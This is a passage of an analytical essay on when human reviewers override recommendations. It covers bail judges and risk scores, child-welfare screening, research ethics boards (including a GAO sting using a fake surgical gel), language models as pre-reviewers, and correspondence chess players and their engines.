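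Other findings fit the blame theory. Virginia's separate score for sex offenders could only raise the maximum recommended sentence, but sentences for these offenders fell overall after the state introduced it. Stevenson and Doleac suspect that a low score gave judges political protection. Many of the judges they interviewed said that a judge faces worse consequences for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who wouldn't have reoffended.

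*Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that, just before an election, bail judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow a recommendation to detain. They went back to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct rates hardly changed. More public scrutiny therefore made judges defer more without improving their decisions.

Avoiding blame cannot fully explain how judges respond to the recommendations, however. A judge who cared only about avoiding blame would almost never overrule a recommendation to detain, because the person she released might commit a crime. In Dane County, the judge rejected nearly half of the recommendations for cash bail but only about a ninth of those for a signature bond. The same group of researchers found a similar pattern among judges in another city, where they studied the value of overrides.

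### Whether the overrides help

It is hard to measure how accurate judges' overrides are in bail cases, because nobody can observe how a detained defendant would have behaved if released. Researchers can follow what happens when a judge releases someone the algorithm recommended detaining, but they have no outcome to check when she detains someone it recommended releasing.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) estimates how detained defendants would have behaved if released, using 37,855 cases heard by 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. The court's rota assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, and the behavior of those defendants suggests how the people detained by stricter judges would have behaved.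 The researchers extended that pattern to estimate what would happen if a court released everyone below the score.

They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 80 people out of 100, they asked how much misconduct there would have been if the court had released the 80 with the lowest scores. This separates skill from leniency. A judge who ranks people's risk the same way as the algorithm, but wants to release more of them than its designers do, does exactly as well as the algorithm on this measure.

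The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations overall, 54% of those to detain and 12% of those to release. On average, their discretion raised the misconduct rate among released defendants by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges chose their overrides no better than chance.

Court records would not normally show which judges were better. The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, at similar scores and for defendants who looked similar on paper. Their experience and political affiliations were also similar, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Their advantage seems to have come from facts that the algorithm ignored. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, while the weaker ones gave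 more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. After a defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became more likely to detain low-risk people in other cases.

This agrees with the earlier calculation that a reviewer's general disagreement with a better-informed proposer is usually mistaken, while an objection based on extra knowledge can be valuable. But a court could not easily restrict the veto to its best judges. Angelova and colleagues could estimate the share of skilled judges fairly well, but their estimates for individual judges were generally too imprecise to identify the skilled ones.

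The 90% figure also depends on how the researchers estimated what detained people would have done if released. If they had allowed for every possibility, from all detained people behaving well to all behaving badly, the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm could have been anywhere from 0% to 98%. The random assignment of judges narrows this range greatly, and several methods of extrapolating gave similar answers. The result is strong evidence about one city, but it doesn't establish a general rate of judicial error.

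The Dane County results seem at first to contradict this. Ben-Michael and colleagues found that always following the algorithm's recommendation would have been less accurate than leaving the decision to the judge, mostly because it would have imposed cash bail on more people who would have behaved well without it. They varied the relative weight of false positives and false negatives from 1:100 to 100:1 and found no weighting at which the data favoured the recommendation alone. When they gave the same facts to Llama 3, an open-source language model, it was also harsher than the judge.

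Much of the conflict may come from differences in what the studies measured. The Dane County comparison used the tool's recommendations as issued, with a strict cutoff that led it to recommend cash bail in about 36% of cases, while the judge set it in 25%. The study of the mid-Atlantic city removed the effect of the cutoff by holding the release rate fixed. A tool can be good at ranking people by risk and still recommend detaining too many of them. In that case, a judge would do better to follow the ranking but not the cutoff. The two places also used different tools, and Dane County's may have been worse.

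An override can look like a mistake when the judge is pursuing a different aim. Virginia's risk score rated young offenders as higher risk because young people reoffend more, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Stevenson and Doleac estimate that strictly following the score would have raised young offenders' chance of jail or prison by 15 percentage points relative to older ones. Because judges could depart from it, the rise was only 4 points. In the published version of the study (2024), they conclude that strict adherence would have put fewer people behind bars overall but led to longer sentences for the young. A more accurate prediction of reoffending doesn't settle which of those results to prefer.

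Racial disparities grew in the Virginia courts where the score had most influence, partly because judges used their discretion more leniently for white defendants with high scores than for black defendants with the same scores. In the mid-Atlantic city, by contrast, the law allowed bail judges to consider only the risk of misconduct, so it is fairer to count their other motives as errors.

### When the score itself is wrong

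A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, accidentally created something close to a seeded test. Staff on the county's child-welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a tool has given most reports a score from 1 to 20, based on records from welfare agencies, courts and other services. For the most worrying scores, a worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the case without an investigation.

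For a time, the tool misread some of those records, often counting past events as zero, so some workers saw a score that was too high or too low. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, later recalculated the scores and compared them with what workers had done. Workers had not been told about the fault, but they were less likely to follow a wrong score, even when departing from it required approval.

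These workers had an advantage over most reviewers because they had heard the call and could look up the family's records. If the tool missed a parent's criminal record, a worker might find it. Noticing this kind of error is also easier than improving on a correct score, which may explain why these workers look so much better than the bail judges. The evidence is limited, though, because most of the faulty scores were close to the right ones, and because De-Arteaga and colleagues judged each override against the corrected score, which is itself only an estimate of the danger to a child.

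Shawn Bushway, Emily Owens and Anne Morrison Piehl studied a similar accidental test of judges in Maryland, where officials had miscalculated some recommended sentences. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, judges tended to discount recommendations that were mistakenly too high, but were more likely to follow ones that were mistakenly too low for violent offences. Albright cites the same study as evidence that even a miscalculated recommendation changes sentences.

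### Offices where staff almost never object

Some European agencies have reported far fewer overrides. Spain's VioGén system estimates how likely someone reported for domestic violence is to attack the victim again, and the police use its risk level to decide how to protect her. A 2022 audit by the Eticas Foundation, a Spanish non-profit, reported that officers kept the system's risk level in about 95% of cases. In Catalonia, prison staff reportedly disagree with about 3% of RisCanvi's results, which score prisoners' risk of reoffending and are used in parole decisions.

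In 2014 Poland introduced a questionnaire that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital-rights group, reported in 2015 that job-centre clerks changed fewer than one profile in a hundred. Poland abandoned the scheme in 2019.

Such low rates raise the question of whether a person is deciding at all, which matters under European rules on automated decisions. The rates alone cannot answer it because, unlike Dane County, these offices did not hide recommendations to see what officials would decide on their own. An override rate of 5% shows very little deference if Spanish police officers would have disagreed with 6% of the risk levels on their own, but if they would have disagreed with 30%, they have handed over most of their authority. Staff who fill in a questionnaire can also steer the result through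 their answers, which override counts do not include.

Evidence from the United States suggests that officials can depend heavily on a recommendation. Albright cites research by David Hausman on Immigration and Customs Enforcement, the federal agency that detains immigrants. The agency's release rate fell by half after it stopped receiving recommendations to release people. But its risk predictions changed at the same time, so the missing recommendations may not account for the whole drop.

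### Why judges refuse more often than clerks

Lack of time may not fully explain the low European rates. Experiments that De-Arteaga and colleagues review find that time pressure can make people rely more on software, but American bail judges are hurried too. In the mid-Atlantic city, they usually decided from the written report before the hearing, which generally lasted less than five minutes, and they still rejected nearly one recommendation in five. A heavy workload may discourage careful overrides more than overrides in general, since rejecting a recommendation on a hunch takes no longer than accepting it.

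Status probably counts for more. A judge has the legal standing to decide, and in most of these courts nobody above her checks each departure from a score. She can also use the score when it helps her. Esthappan (2025), in *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments*, interviewed judges in four large US criminal courts and found that they used scores strategically to manage competing pressures. A clerk in a job centre has a manager, and a changed profile may be the only part of the clerk's daily work that the manager notices. Polish clerks reportedly gave fear of their superiors and lack of time as reasons for not changing the computer's choice.

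The Allegheny workers show that low status doesn't make deference inevitable. They were ordinary county employees, and they overrode faulty scores even when a supervisor had to agree. They also had plenty of information they could use to persuade the supervisor.

The effort of justifying a refusal matters too. In Kentucky, a judge could reject the recommendation by saying a couple of words, such as "flight risk", over the phone. In Virginia, judges had to give a written reason for going outside the ordinary sentencing guidelines, and about 80% of sentences stayed within them. But judges could ignore the recommendation to divert a low-risk offender without explanation if the sentence was still within the guidelines, and fewer than half of those offenders were diverted. This comparison is rough because a range of sentences is easier to comply with than a single recommendation, but the difference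 is in the direction one would expect if having to explain a refusal discourages it.

Nobody has yet varied these conditions at random, so their relative importance is a matter of judgement. A court could find out by requiring a written reason for overrides in a randomly chosen half of its cases, then comparing the number of overrides and the results. Fewer overrides would be an improvement only if the bad ones disappeared faster than the good ones. The mid-Atlantic findings suggest that asking judges to cite any fact missing from the score would not be enough, because the weaker judges also had such facts in mind. Judges would need to know which of these facts predict misconduct, and courts seldom give them the feedback they would need to learn this.

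## Research ethics boards and routine approval

American research ethics boards almost never reject a study, whereas bail judges reject many of the recommendations they receive. But the boards require changes to a large share of studies before approving them, so any assessment of the boards depends on what those changes achieve.

### What a board may refuse

Americans call a research ethics board an institutional review board, or IRB. Congress made research institutions set them up in 1974, after abuses such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors observed black men with syphilis for 40 years without treating them. The country has about 2,300 boards, according to *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Most boards belong to universities, but some are independent companies that charge for each review.

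A board can approve a study, require changes or reject it. Kutz (2009), in *Human Subjects Research*, lists what a board must establish before it approves a study. The study must keep risks to participants as low as possible, and those risks must be reasonable given the likely benefits and the value of the knowledge gained. Participants must give informed consent, and the researchers must protect their privacy. Nobody may test an experimental drug or device on people until a board has approved the study.

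The investigator who runs a study nearly always knows more about it than the board does. She has often spent years in the field, and she writes the documents that the board reads. A board needs only five members, including one scientist, one non-scientist and one person with no other tie to the institution. *Institutional Review Boards* (1998), a report by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services, found that many boards lacked the scientific expertise to assess subjects such as gene testing. They could hire consultants, but that cost money and slowed them down.

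A board that knows less than the investigator can still be useful, because she wants her study to go ahead while the participants bear the risk. A lay member may also be better than a specialist at noticing that an ordinary patient wouldn't understand a form.

### From submission to approval

*Evaluation of NIH Implementation of Section 491* (Bell, Whiton and Connelly, 1998) gives the fullest picture of how boards work. It draws on a survey of more than 2,000 people involved with 491 boards, and its figures, mostly from 1995, show how a typical study moved through review.

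The investigator writes a protocol, the detailed plan of the study, and a consent form telling participants what will happen to them and what could go wrong. Preparing these papers and answering the board's questions takes her about five hours. Some low-risk studies are exempt, and others get an expedited review by one or a few members, but 58% go to a full meeting. At 80% of boards, one or two members read the protocol closely beforehand and report to the rest. The board then discusses the protocol, usually asks for something, and approves it once the investigator has complied. A full review takes a median of 48 days from submission to decision.

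Board meetings can be hurried. At the six medical centres that the HHS Office of Inspector General visited, a recent meeting had typically lasted two and a half hours and covered 18 new protocols, 9 expedited reviews, 43 amendments and 21 reports of harm to participants. That left an average of less than 100 seconds for each of the 91 items. Even if members had ignored everything except the new protocols, they would have had about eight minutes for each. On some boards, the other members said little or nothing unless an assigned reader raised a concern, so two readers could in practice decide for a board of fifteen.

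Bell and colleagues found that the busiest tenth of boards spent an average of three minutes of meeting time on each new protocol that went to the full board, and the least busy tenth spent 21. A national survey in the 1970s had found an average of almost an hour. Easier cases don't seem to explain the busy boards' speed, because high-volume boards handled a larger share of medical research than the others. But meeting time leaves out most of the work. Everyone involved, including office staff, spent a combined total of about seven hours on each first review at the busiest boards and about fifteen at the least busy. Even seven hours is far more than the three minutes a Utah judge typically spends on a warrant.

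### What boards change

Rejection was already rare in the 1970s. The survey from that decade found that boards rejected about 20 of 2,500 protocols, or 0.8%, but modified 55%. In a smaller survey in the early 1980s, the average board received 133 proposals a year, sent back 52 for revision and rejected one. In 1995, 43% of investigators said they had changed their protocol because of issues the board raised, with 49% saying so after a full review and 24% after an expedited one.

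Most of these changes concerned wording. Of the investigators who had to change something, 78% changed the consent form and only 6% changed the scientific design. Boards therefore altered the consent form in about a third of all protocols, but the design in fewer than 3%. In trials that ran at many hospitals under a shared protocol, more than half of boards changed the consent form at least half the time, but only 3% changed the research procedures that often.

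Sixty percent of board chairs said they often saw forms full of jargon, but hardly any said they often saw studies with unjustified risks. Good study designs could explain this pattern, but so could board members who can't judge a design, since anyone can spot jargon.

A 1982 experiment by Jerry Goldman and Martin Katz supports the less flattering explanation. According to a summary by the National Academies, they gave 22 university boards three protocols with serious ethical problems, flawed designs and incomplete consent forms. Bell and colleagues report that Goldman and Katz concluded few boards consistently examined research designs with much care, and many rejected a project only when its scientific flaws were glaring. The boards had agreed to take part, so they had good reason to be careful.

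Another scholar, Levine, replied that boards were never designed to judge scientific methods and should not try. Goldman and Katz answered that nobody can weigh a study's risks against its benefits without asking whether its methods can produce the promised knowledge. They seem right, since even a small risk is hard to justify in a study that cannot answer its question. But this only means that somebody must check the design, which a separate scientific panel could do, provided that the ethics board sees the result.

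### Whether the changes protect anyone

Critics can accuse boards of approving the science with little scrutiny while editing the wording of consent forms. Defenders can reply that the consent form matters, and that investigators design safer studies because they know a board will review their plans.

A bad consent form can contribute to serious harm. In 2002, a 47-year-old man died in Texas during a trial of an antipsychotic drug, after 22 days of fever, severe diarrhoea, a rapid heartbeat and kidney failure. According to Kutz, the drug's warning label listed some of these effects, but the board had failed to make sure participants heard about them.

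It is less clear that boards' usual edits prevent such failures. Hammerschmidt and Keane studied consent forms before and after review in 1992. Bell and colleagues report that review made no form easier by more than one school grade, and that most potential participants still couldn't have understood the forms. This measures only reading difficulty, and a board might add a missing risk without making the text simpler. Even so, boards noticed difficult language more than any other fault and were not fixing it.

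When asked about their latest protocol, 39% of investigators said the board's review had strengthened the protection of participants, 60% saw no difference and 1% thought it had weakened it. Those who had made changes were about one and a half times as likely to see an improvement as those who had not. Together these figures imply that roughly half of the investigators who changed something thought the review had helped, as did about a third of those who changed nothing. Investigators who saw an improvement without changing anything may have been polite, or may have been thinking of the care they took before submitting.

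Other answers offer some support for this deterrent effect. When asked what protects participants at their institution, 64% of investigators gave a high rating to the steps investigators take to win approval, and 58% gave one to the board's own actions. Among chairs, the figures were 68% and 82%. Each group may be overrating its own role, but most chairs also thought that much of the protection came from work done before the board saw anything.

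Bell and colleagues concluded that the system gave adequate protection at a reasonable cost. Their evidence was largely the opinion of people who ran the system or had to use it, and they did not survey research participants. Among the chairs, 98% agreed that their own board protected participants. When the HHS Office of Inspector General asked officials why they believed this, they nearly always cited the lack of serious problems or complaints. A careless board could also have no serious problems or complaints if its investigators were careful.

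### The surgical gel that did not exist

Between January 2008 and March 2009, the GAO tested ethics boards with a fake study. Gregory Kutz's investigators invented a company called Device Med-Systems, with a mailbox for an address, and a product called Adhesiabloc, a gel to help women heal after abdominal surgery. They modelled the gel on an actual product that the federal regulator of drugs and medical devices, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had taken off sale, according to The Scientist's *Trial safety lacking, says GAO*. Adhesiabloc matched several of the FDA's examples of a high-risk device. The investigators wrote a vague protocol, forged a medical licence for an imaginary researcher and sent the package to three independent boards, which they picked because the boards' initial paperwork looked light.

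Coast IRB, a company in Colorado, discussed the protocol at a full meeting. Its members asked for a consent form at a fifth-grade reading level, and the investigators wrote one from medical information they found online. The board then approved the study unanimously, describing the gel in its minutes as "probably very safe". The application falsely stated that the FDA had already cleared the device, and Coast accepted this as a reason to skip further risk assessment. A quick search of the FDA's public database would have shown no such clearance. Coast also never asked to see the animal studies mentioned in the protocol.

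Coast missed the danger in this study, but a survey would have counted the study as modified by a board, because Coast made the most common kind of change.

Argus IRB in Arizona and Fox IRB in Illinois would not approve the study. One asked for the results of the animal tests, and the other for the diagram on which the surgeon would mark his incisions. The GAO's investigators, who had no medical training, gave up because forging convincing answers would have taken too much time and expertise. A member of one board later called the protocol the "riskiest thing I've ever seen on this board". Like Aghion and Tirole's uninformed principal, each board could insist on evidence of safety without having to find the danger itself.

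Argus and Fox recognised that the product was dangerous, but neither they nor Coast questioned the researcher's invented CV or forged licence.

The test is weak evidence of how common lax boards are. Even if the GAO had chosen its three boards at random, one approval would be compatible with a true approval rate anywhere from about 1% to 91%.

Kutz and his team also set up a fake board, with invented officials and advertisements promising "Fast Approval!" A real company sent it a protocol, asking to add a clinic to a trial that involved invasive surgery, and five others made enquiries. HHS added the fake board to its public register, then accepted the fake company's assurance. Researchers must give this promise to follow federal rules before they can get federal money for studies on people. Three employees handled about 600 such registrations and assurances a month without checking whether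 they were true. HHS officials said that more checking wouldn't be worthwhile even with more staff. Yet staff at one of the boards that turned the gel down said that the assurance number, issued without a proper check, had made the company look credible.

Coast discovered the deception on March 6, 2009, about five months after approving the study, and reported it as a fraud, according to CenterWatch's *IRB Uncovers Congressional 'Sting' Operation*. At a congressional hearing later that month, its chief executive, Daniel Dueber, complained of an "elaborate scheme" that had damaged the business (Medical Device Daily, 2009). In April, Coast agreed to stop taking on new FDA-regulated studies, and it closed soon afterwards.

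### Why one lax board is enough

The company behind Adhesiabloc needed only one approval, so two refusals out of three would not have protected patients. If each board independently approves a dangerous study with probability *p*, a sponsor who applies to *n* boards will get at least one approval with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 10%, applying to ten boards gives a 65% chance. The sponsor has the same advantage as the Utah police officers who waited for a lenient judge, but the sponsor also pays the reviewer.

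Boards that depend on fees have a reason to be quick and agreeable. Coast, one such board, advertised a 48-hour turnaround and offered a coupon for a free first review, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *Human research subjects protection*. In 1998, the HHS Office of Inspector General recommended requiring sponsors and investigators to tell a board about any earlier review of the same plan, which would make it harder to hide a refusal.

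Independent boards have since taken on a larger share of reviews of research on investigational drugs, rising from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021, according to the GAO. This does not show that standards have fallen, because Argus and Fox were independent too, and university boards have their own reasons to be lenient. At one of the medical centres in the 1998 review, research brought in nearly $200 million, about a quarter of the operating budget.

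Inspections are too rare to show whether review works. One of the two HHS agencies that oversee boards aims for only three or four routine inspections a year. At that rate, it would need more than 500 years to visit all 2,300 boards, although the FDA also inspects boards. Inspections in the 1990s mostly checked paperwork, such as attendance and whether minutes were complete. In 1998, the HHS Office of Inspector General complained that boards and HHS did little to find out whether review worked. Twenty-five years later, the GAO found that the responsible agencies still had not assessed how effective boards are, according to the University of Pennsylvania. The GAO recommended that the agencies look for ways to measure this, JD Supra reported. One way would be to repeat the Adhesiabloc test on a random sample of boards.

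### How boards lost part of their annual review

Boards used to have to re-review every study they oversaw at least once a year. These continuing reviews made up 41% of all reviews in 1995, but each took about a seventh as much effort as a first review. The HHS Office of Inspector General watched one board approve several annual reviews and amendments in the last 15 minutes of a long meeting. One board member said he checked whether any patient had died and, if none had, generally asked no questions.

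In an earlier inquiry into trials of four medical devices, the same office found that one research team had implanted a device in three times as many people as the board had allowed, and that another had continued for six weeks after the board suspended its study. Boards rarely visited research sites and relied on what investigators told them, so even a careful reading of the annual report might not have revealed either problem.

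The office wanted stronger continuing review, but the government later dropped much of it for low-risk research. A revised version of the Common Rule, the regulations that most federal agencies apply to research on people, took general effect in January 2019. It ended compulsory annual review for most new studies that qualify for expedited review because they pose minimal risk, and for those with only data analysis or routine follow-up left. A board can still require the review if it records its reasons. The FDA's separate rules continued to require annual review of the trials it regulates.

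The revision lets low-risk studies continue without renewed approval, but the board can still stop them. Investigators must also still ask permission to change a study and must report unexpected harm. Under the old rule, approval expired unless the board renewed it. In 1995, 37% of chairs said their board had suspended or ended at least one study during the year. The most common reason, given for 48% of these boards, was that an investigator had failed to get approval to continue. Only 19% mentioned harm to a participant. Much of the reported use of this power therefore enforced the renewal requirement itself.

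The change could free only a little of members' time for riskier studies, although that was the argument for it. On the 1995 figures, ending every annual review in the country would have freed enough effort for only about 16% more first reviews, and the new rule ended only some annual reviews. The best justification for the rule is that perfunctory checks of harmless studies protected almost nobody.

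### Language models as first readers

Several research groups have tested whether language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can take over some of the reading. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Quality Control in Research Ethics Review* tested three models on 32 standard questions about each of six clinical trial applications. Claude was the most accurate and took about 7 minutes, compared with 14 for ChatGPT and 23 for Copilot. Two reviewers who didn't know which model had written each answer rated 78% of Claude's answers "very good", compared with 57% and 45% for the other two models. Six applications is a very small sample, and newer models are far more capable.

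Fukataki, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *Developing artificial intelligence tools for institutional review board pre-review*, tested how accurately and consistently two older OpenAI models could identify a study's aims, design, risks and benefits from Japanese documents. Neither experiment measured whether a board using such software would stop dangerous studies more often.

*What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) lists proposals for models to check ethics applications for missing parts, summarise them for board members and compare them with past decisions. People keep the final decision in all of these proposals, and several of the underlying studies call for human oversight. But many boards already rely on one or two members' account of a protocol. If those members start from a model's summary, the whole board may see only the problems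 the model picked out.

In the interview *Chat-IRB?*, Joel Seah, who helped devise a proposed model of that name, discusses the risk that reviewers might come to treat such a model as an expert and accept its advice at face value. Some deference might be reasonable if the model proved reliable and the board had little training in ethics. The proposal treats boards' past decisions as useful training data. Boards have mostly corrected consent forms, so a model that learned from them could become very good at that and remain poor at judging risk. In *Ethicists flirt with AI to review human research*, Zhao (2025) also reports a worry that commercial boards would use the software mainly to work faster.

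Applicants are getting help as well. Appalachian State University's *Introducing the App State IRB AI Proofreading Tool* describes software that points out inconsistencies and unclear answers in a draft before the board sees it. This will save honest researchers time, but it will also remove the faults that boards are best at catching, so a neat application will be weaker evidence that the researcher took care.

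Language models also make fraud easier. Argus and Fox stopped the GAO's investigators by asking for documents that laypeople could not easily forge in 2008. A model could now help write a plausible report of animal tests within minutes. Boards that want the same protection will have to check claims against sources outside the application, for instance by searching the FDA's database, confirming a doctor's licence with the state that issued it or calling the laboratory that supposedly ran the tests.

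## Correspondence chess players who may overrule their engines

Correspondence chess, in which opponents send each other moves over months or years, is easier to study than bail decisions or ethics reviews because every game ends in a public result. Bail judges and ethics boards leave little evidence of whether their objections were right. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) runs the world championship. Under its rulebook, *ICCF Rules* (2026), players may consult chess engines, which calculate and recommend moves, but "must decide their own moves". The engine therefore proposes moves, and the player reviews them and can veto any of them.

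Most of the usual reasons for rubber-stamping are absent from correspondence chess. Players normally have 50 days for every ten moves, and no superior can punish them for disagreeing with the software. The engine has no interests that conflict with theirs, and players bear the loss if they accept a bad move. If players still defer to the engine, the most likely reason is that it plays better than they do. The public record contains the moves but not what each engine recommended, so nobody can calculate an override rate from it.

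### The centaurs of 2005 to 2008

People once seemed to add a good deal to their engines' play. In *freestyle* chess, players could use computers without restriction during games that lasted a few hours, and a team of people and machines became known as a *centaur*. The PAL Group of Abu Dhabi sponsored the largest freestyle competitions, eight events held between 2005 and 2008. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* (2013), by the computer scientist Kenneth Regan, compared them with tournaments between engines.

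Regan used a newer engine, Stockfish 4, to evaluate the moves. He ranked 850 freestyle performances, each covering at least 100 moves, alongside 849 performances by engines playing alone in the same years. Two equally good groups would each have filled about half of the top places. Ranked by how often they played the move Stockfish rated best, freestyle teams took 85 of the top 100 places. Ranked by average error, or how much worse their moves were by Stockfish's evaluation, they took slightly fewer than half of the top places.

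Both results could hold if the teams found the best move more often but made larger mistakes when they missed it. Regan pointed instead to one series of engine matches, CEGT, in which the engines made unusually small errors. Those engines had two hours for their first 40 moves, while freestyle teams had 60 to 90 minutes for the whole game plus a few seconds per move. The engines may therefore have kept up with the teams because they had more time. Regan's study suggests that people were useful partners for the engines of that period, but it cannot separate the effect of human judgement from the benefit of running several programs at once.

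### Finals without winners

Wins have since become rare in correspondence chess. Hans Berliner won by three points in the world championship that ended in 1968. The Washington Times (2016) reported that 87% of games in the 28th final, which ran from 2013 to 2016, ended in draws. The champion, Croatian engineer Leonardo Ljubicic, won four games and drew twelve. He said that success depended on the patience to "feed the computer with more good ideas than your opponent".

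Jon Edwards, an American, won the 32nd final in 2022 with two wins and 14 draws. The results he published in *USA's Jon Edwards Wins the ICCF World Championship* (2023) show that 17 of the 136 games had a winner, but one player lost 13 of those. Only four of the 120 games among the other 16 players had a winner.

Edwards tied with three rivals. Each of the four had beaten the last-placed player and one other opponent, and Edwards took the title because his other opponent finished half a point higher than theirs. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023), he adds that one of his two wins came from a clerical error. If that game had ended in a draw, he would have finished half a point behind all three.

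Nobody won a game through play in the 33rd final, which ran from November 2022 to August 2025. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, counts 126 draws and ten wins. All ten wins were awarded because the former world champion Aleksandr Dronov died suddenly, and the ten opponents who received them shared the title.

| | Wins | Draws | Losses | Points each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
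| Ten joint champions | 1 | 15 | 0 | 8½ |
| Six other players | 0 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| Dronov | 0 | 6 | 10 | 3 |

The six other players missed the title because they had drawn with Dronov. The ICCF has since changed its rules so that, in individual events, adjudicators normally decide a dead player's unfinished games. If they had judged all ten of Dronov's to be draws, the final would have ended in a 17-way tie. By August 2026, players had finished 54% of the games in the 34th final, and Tani (2026) reports that these were all draws too.

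### A bishop move the engines rejected

Edwards argues that people still matter. One of his best examples is a 2017 tournament game against Evgeny Lobanov, then the Russian correspondence champion.

An engine judges a move by working through the possible replies, the answers to those replies and so on, then scoring the positions that result. If each side always had 30 moves to choose from, there would be about 20 trillion ways to play the next nine moves, counting both sides. Edwards's two machines, which evaluate nearly 100 million positions a second, would need more than two days to go through them all, and over five years to look two moves further. Engines therefore have to spend less effort on lines that look bad early on.

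Edwards, playing White, wanted to move a bishop one square. His opponent could respond by harassing White's pieces with the queen, exchanging a pair of knights and advancing a pawn to trap White's remaining knight at the edge of the board. White seemed to be losing the knight for nothing, so the engines rejected the bishop move, even after running for days.

On the ninth move of this line, however, White can use the bishop to capture a pawn next to the black king. If the king takes the bishop, White is even further behind in material, but the king loses its cover, and White's queen and a rook can attack it before Black can organise a defence. Edwards had written a book about this type of sacrifice. When he restarted the engine from the position after the sacrifice, it eventually confirmed that White was winning.

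Lobanov often played this opening, but he realised the danger only after two more moves. He tried another defence and lost. Soon afterwards, Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion in ordinary chess, reached the same position and played a different move.

### Overruling a move and choosing what to analyse

Edwards had prepared this move before the game and checked it with an engine. He chose which line the engine should analyze, then accepted its evaluation. He didn't overrule the engine, because overruling means rejecting an engine's choice after it has properly analyzed the alternative.

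Directing the engine's analysis demands less of a player than overruling its result. By the earlier deference calculation, most objections to a much better proposer are mistaken, and a mistaken objection can lose the game, whereas a mistaken suggestion about what to analyse only wastes computer time. A player could be wrong nine times out of ten and still benefit from the tenth suggestion, provided the engine evaluates a good idea correctly once the player points it out.

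Edwards went against the engines in the 32nd final, in a 119-move game against Sergey Osipov. His long-term plan required moving a knight to a square that the engines rated poorly, and he moved it there. For much of the game, though, the engine gave more than a dozen moves the same score, so he was not overruling it when he chose among them.

Edwards planned to make Osipov push a particular pawn, which would leave Black's position open to attack. He needed 37 moves to force one step. He thought he could force the next, but only by playing more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, which would have allowed Osipov to claim a draw. Edwards tried another approach, and the game was drawn anyway. The engines may have been unable to find his plan, but the result doesn't prove that it was better than theirs.

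Edwards also credits people with choosing the opening, which can matter more than any later move. With White, he looks for positions with locked pawns and many pieces still on the board, because exchanging pieces often makes it easy for the opponent's engine to draw. With Black, he gave up a favourite defence because it had become too risky against modern engines. The forum discussion *32nd World Correspondence Champion is an American* reports that he planned solid openings for his eight games with Black in the final, and that all eight ended quickly in draws. Some of this is human skill, but part of it is putting the engine's evaluation ahead of his own taste.

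The opposing view is that faster computers would make this guidance unnecessary, and Edwards provides some of the best evidence for it. He says that Russian players did badly in a recent team world championship mainly because sanctions kept them from getting powerful computers, and he attributes his win over Lobanov partly to the same problem. A program could also imitate his method in that game by following each rejected line for several moves and restarting the search from there. It would waste time on many lines Edwards would have known to ignore, but with enough computing power that would matter less.

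Engines have also improved since the Lobanov game. Edwards wrote in 2023 that programs using neural networks had changed everything, and that people's main remaining hope might be slow manoeuvring in locked positions. That was his approach against Osipov. One reader went further in a comment on *Not all draws are the same* (2025), an article by the correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel. The reader wrote that correspondence chess is no longer necessary, because engines play each other without human help in the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC).

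The finals fit this conclusion better than Edwards's, since players who regularly found winning ideas that their opponents' engines could not find ought to win more games. But his strongest reply is that anyone who thinks an ordinary laptop running Stockfish could draw with correspondence grandmasters should prove it.

### A match that could settle the argument

Draws alone cannot show that people contribute nothing. Two players who both improve on their engines may still draw with each other. If chess is a draw with good play, a better move will often leave the result unchanged. A player might also save an engine from a losing mistake and only draw. Every finalist is a person with an engine, so the finals include no engine playing alone for comparison.

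A fair test would match people assisted by engines against the same engines playing alone, with equal computers and equal time. The unaided engines should have a program that automatically re-examines rejected lines, because otherwise the people might win only by making their engines search more widely. Another group of players could suggest lines for analysis but would have to accept the engine's final choice. Comparing them with players who could overrule the engine would show whether the veto itself improved results.

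From ordinary openings, such a match would take a very large number of games. Nickel says that about 98% of games in many tournaments are drawn. If the assisted players won three-quarters of the remaining games, they would need about 800 games to build a lead of 12 wins to 4. Even if the two sides were equally strong, the assisted players would get a lead at least that large by luck about 4% of the time.

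The test would be much shorter if games started from positions that favour one side. Each pair of opponents would play the same position twice, once from each side. Equal opponents should usually split the two games or draw both, while a stronger one would sometimes win from the better side and draw from the worse. If a fifth of these pairs of games had an overall winner, 160 games would produce the same 16 decisive results. *Fewer Draws, More Fun* (Ambanelli, Ciancarini and colleagues, 2025) describes a search for starting positions with a 75% chance of a win, partly as a way to rank the strongest engines.

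The ICCF is already trying out unbalanced positions, though its purpose is different: to make games more varied and engaging. Bokar (2025), in *Exciting New ICCF & TCEC Collaboration*, announced an unrated trial using openings selected with TCEC's help. It began in September 2025 with two sections of seven highly rated players each. Each pair in a section meets twice, for a total of 42 games (*Unbalanced Openings Test Tournament 1 Section B*, 2025). Harvey Williamson, one of the players, wrote in a forum discussion that he expected 99% of the games to have a winner (*ICCF tries to value draws*, 2025). But both sides in every game are people with engines, so even many wins would not show whether the people were responsible for them.

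### Why players keep the last word

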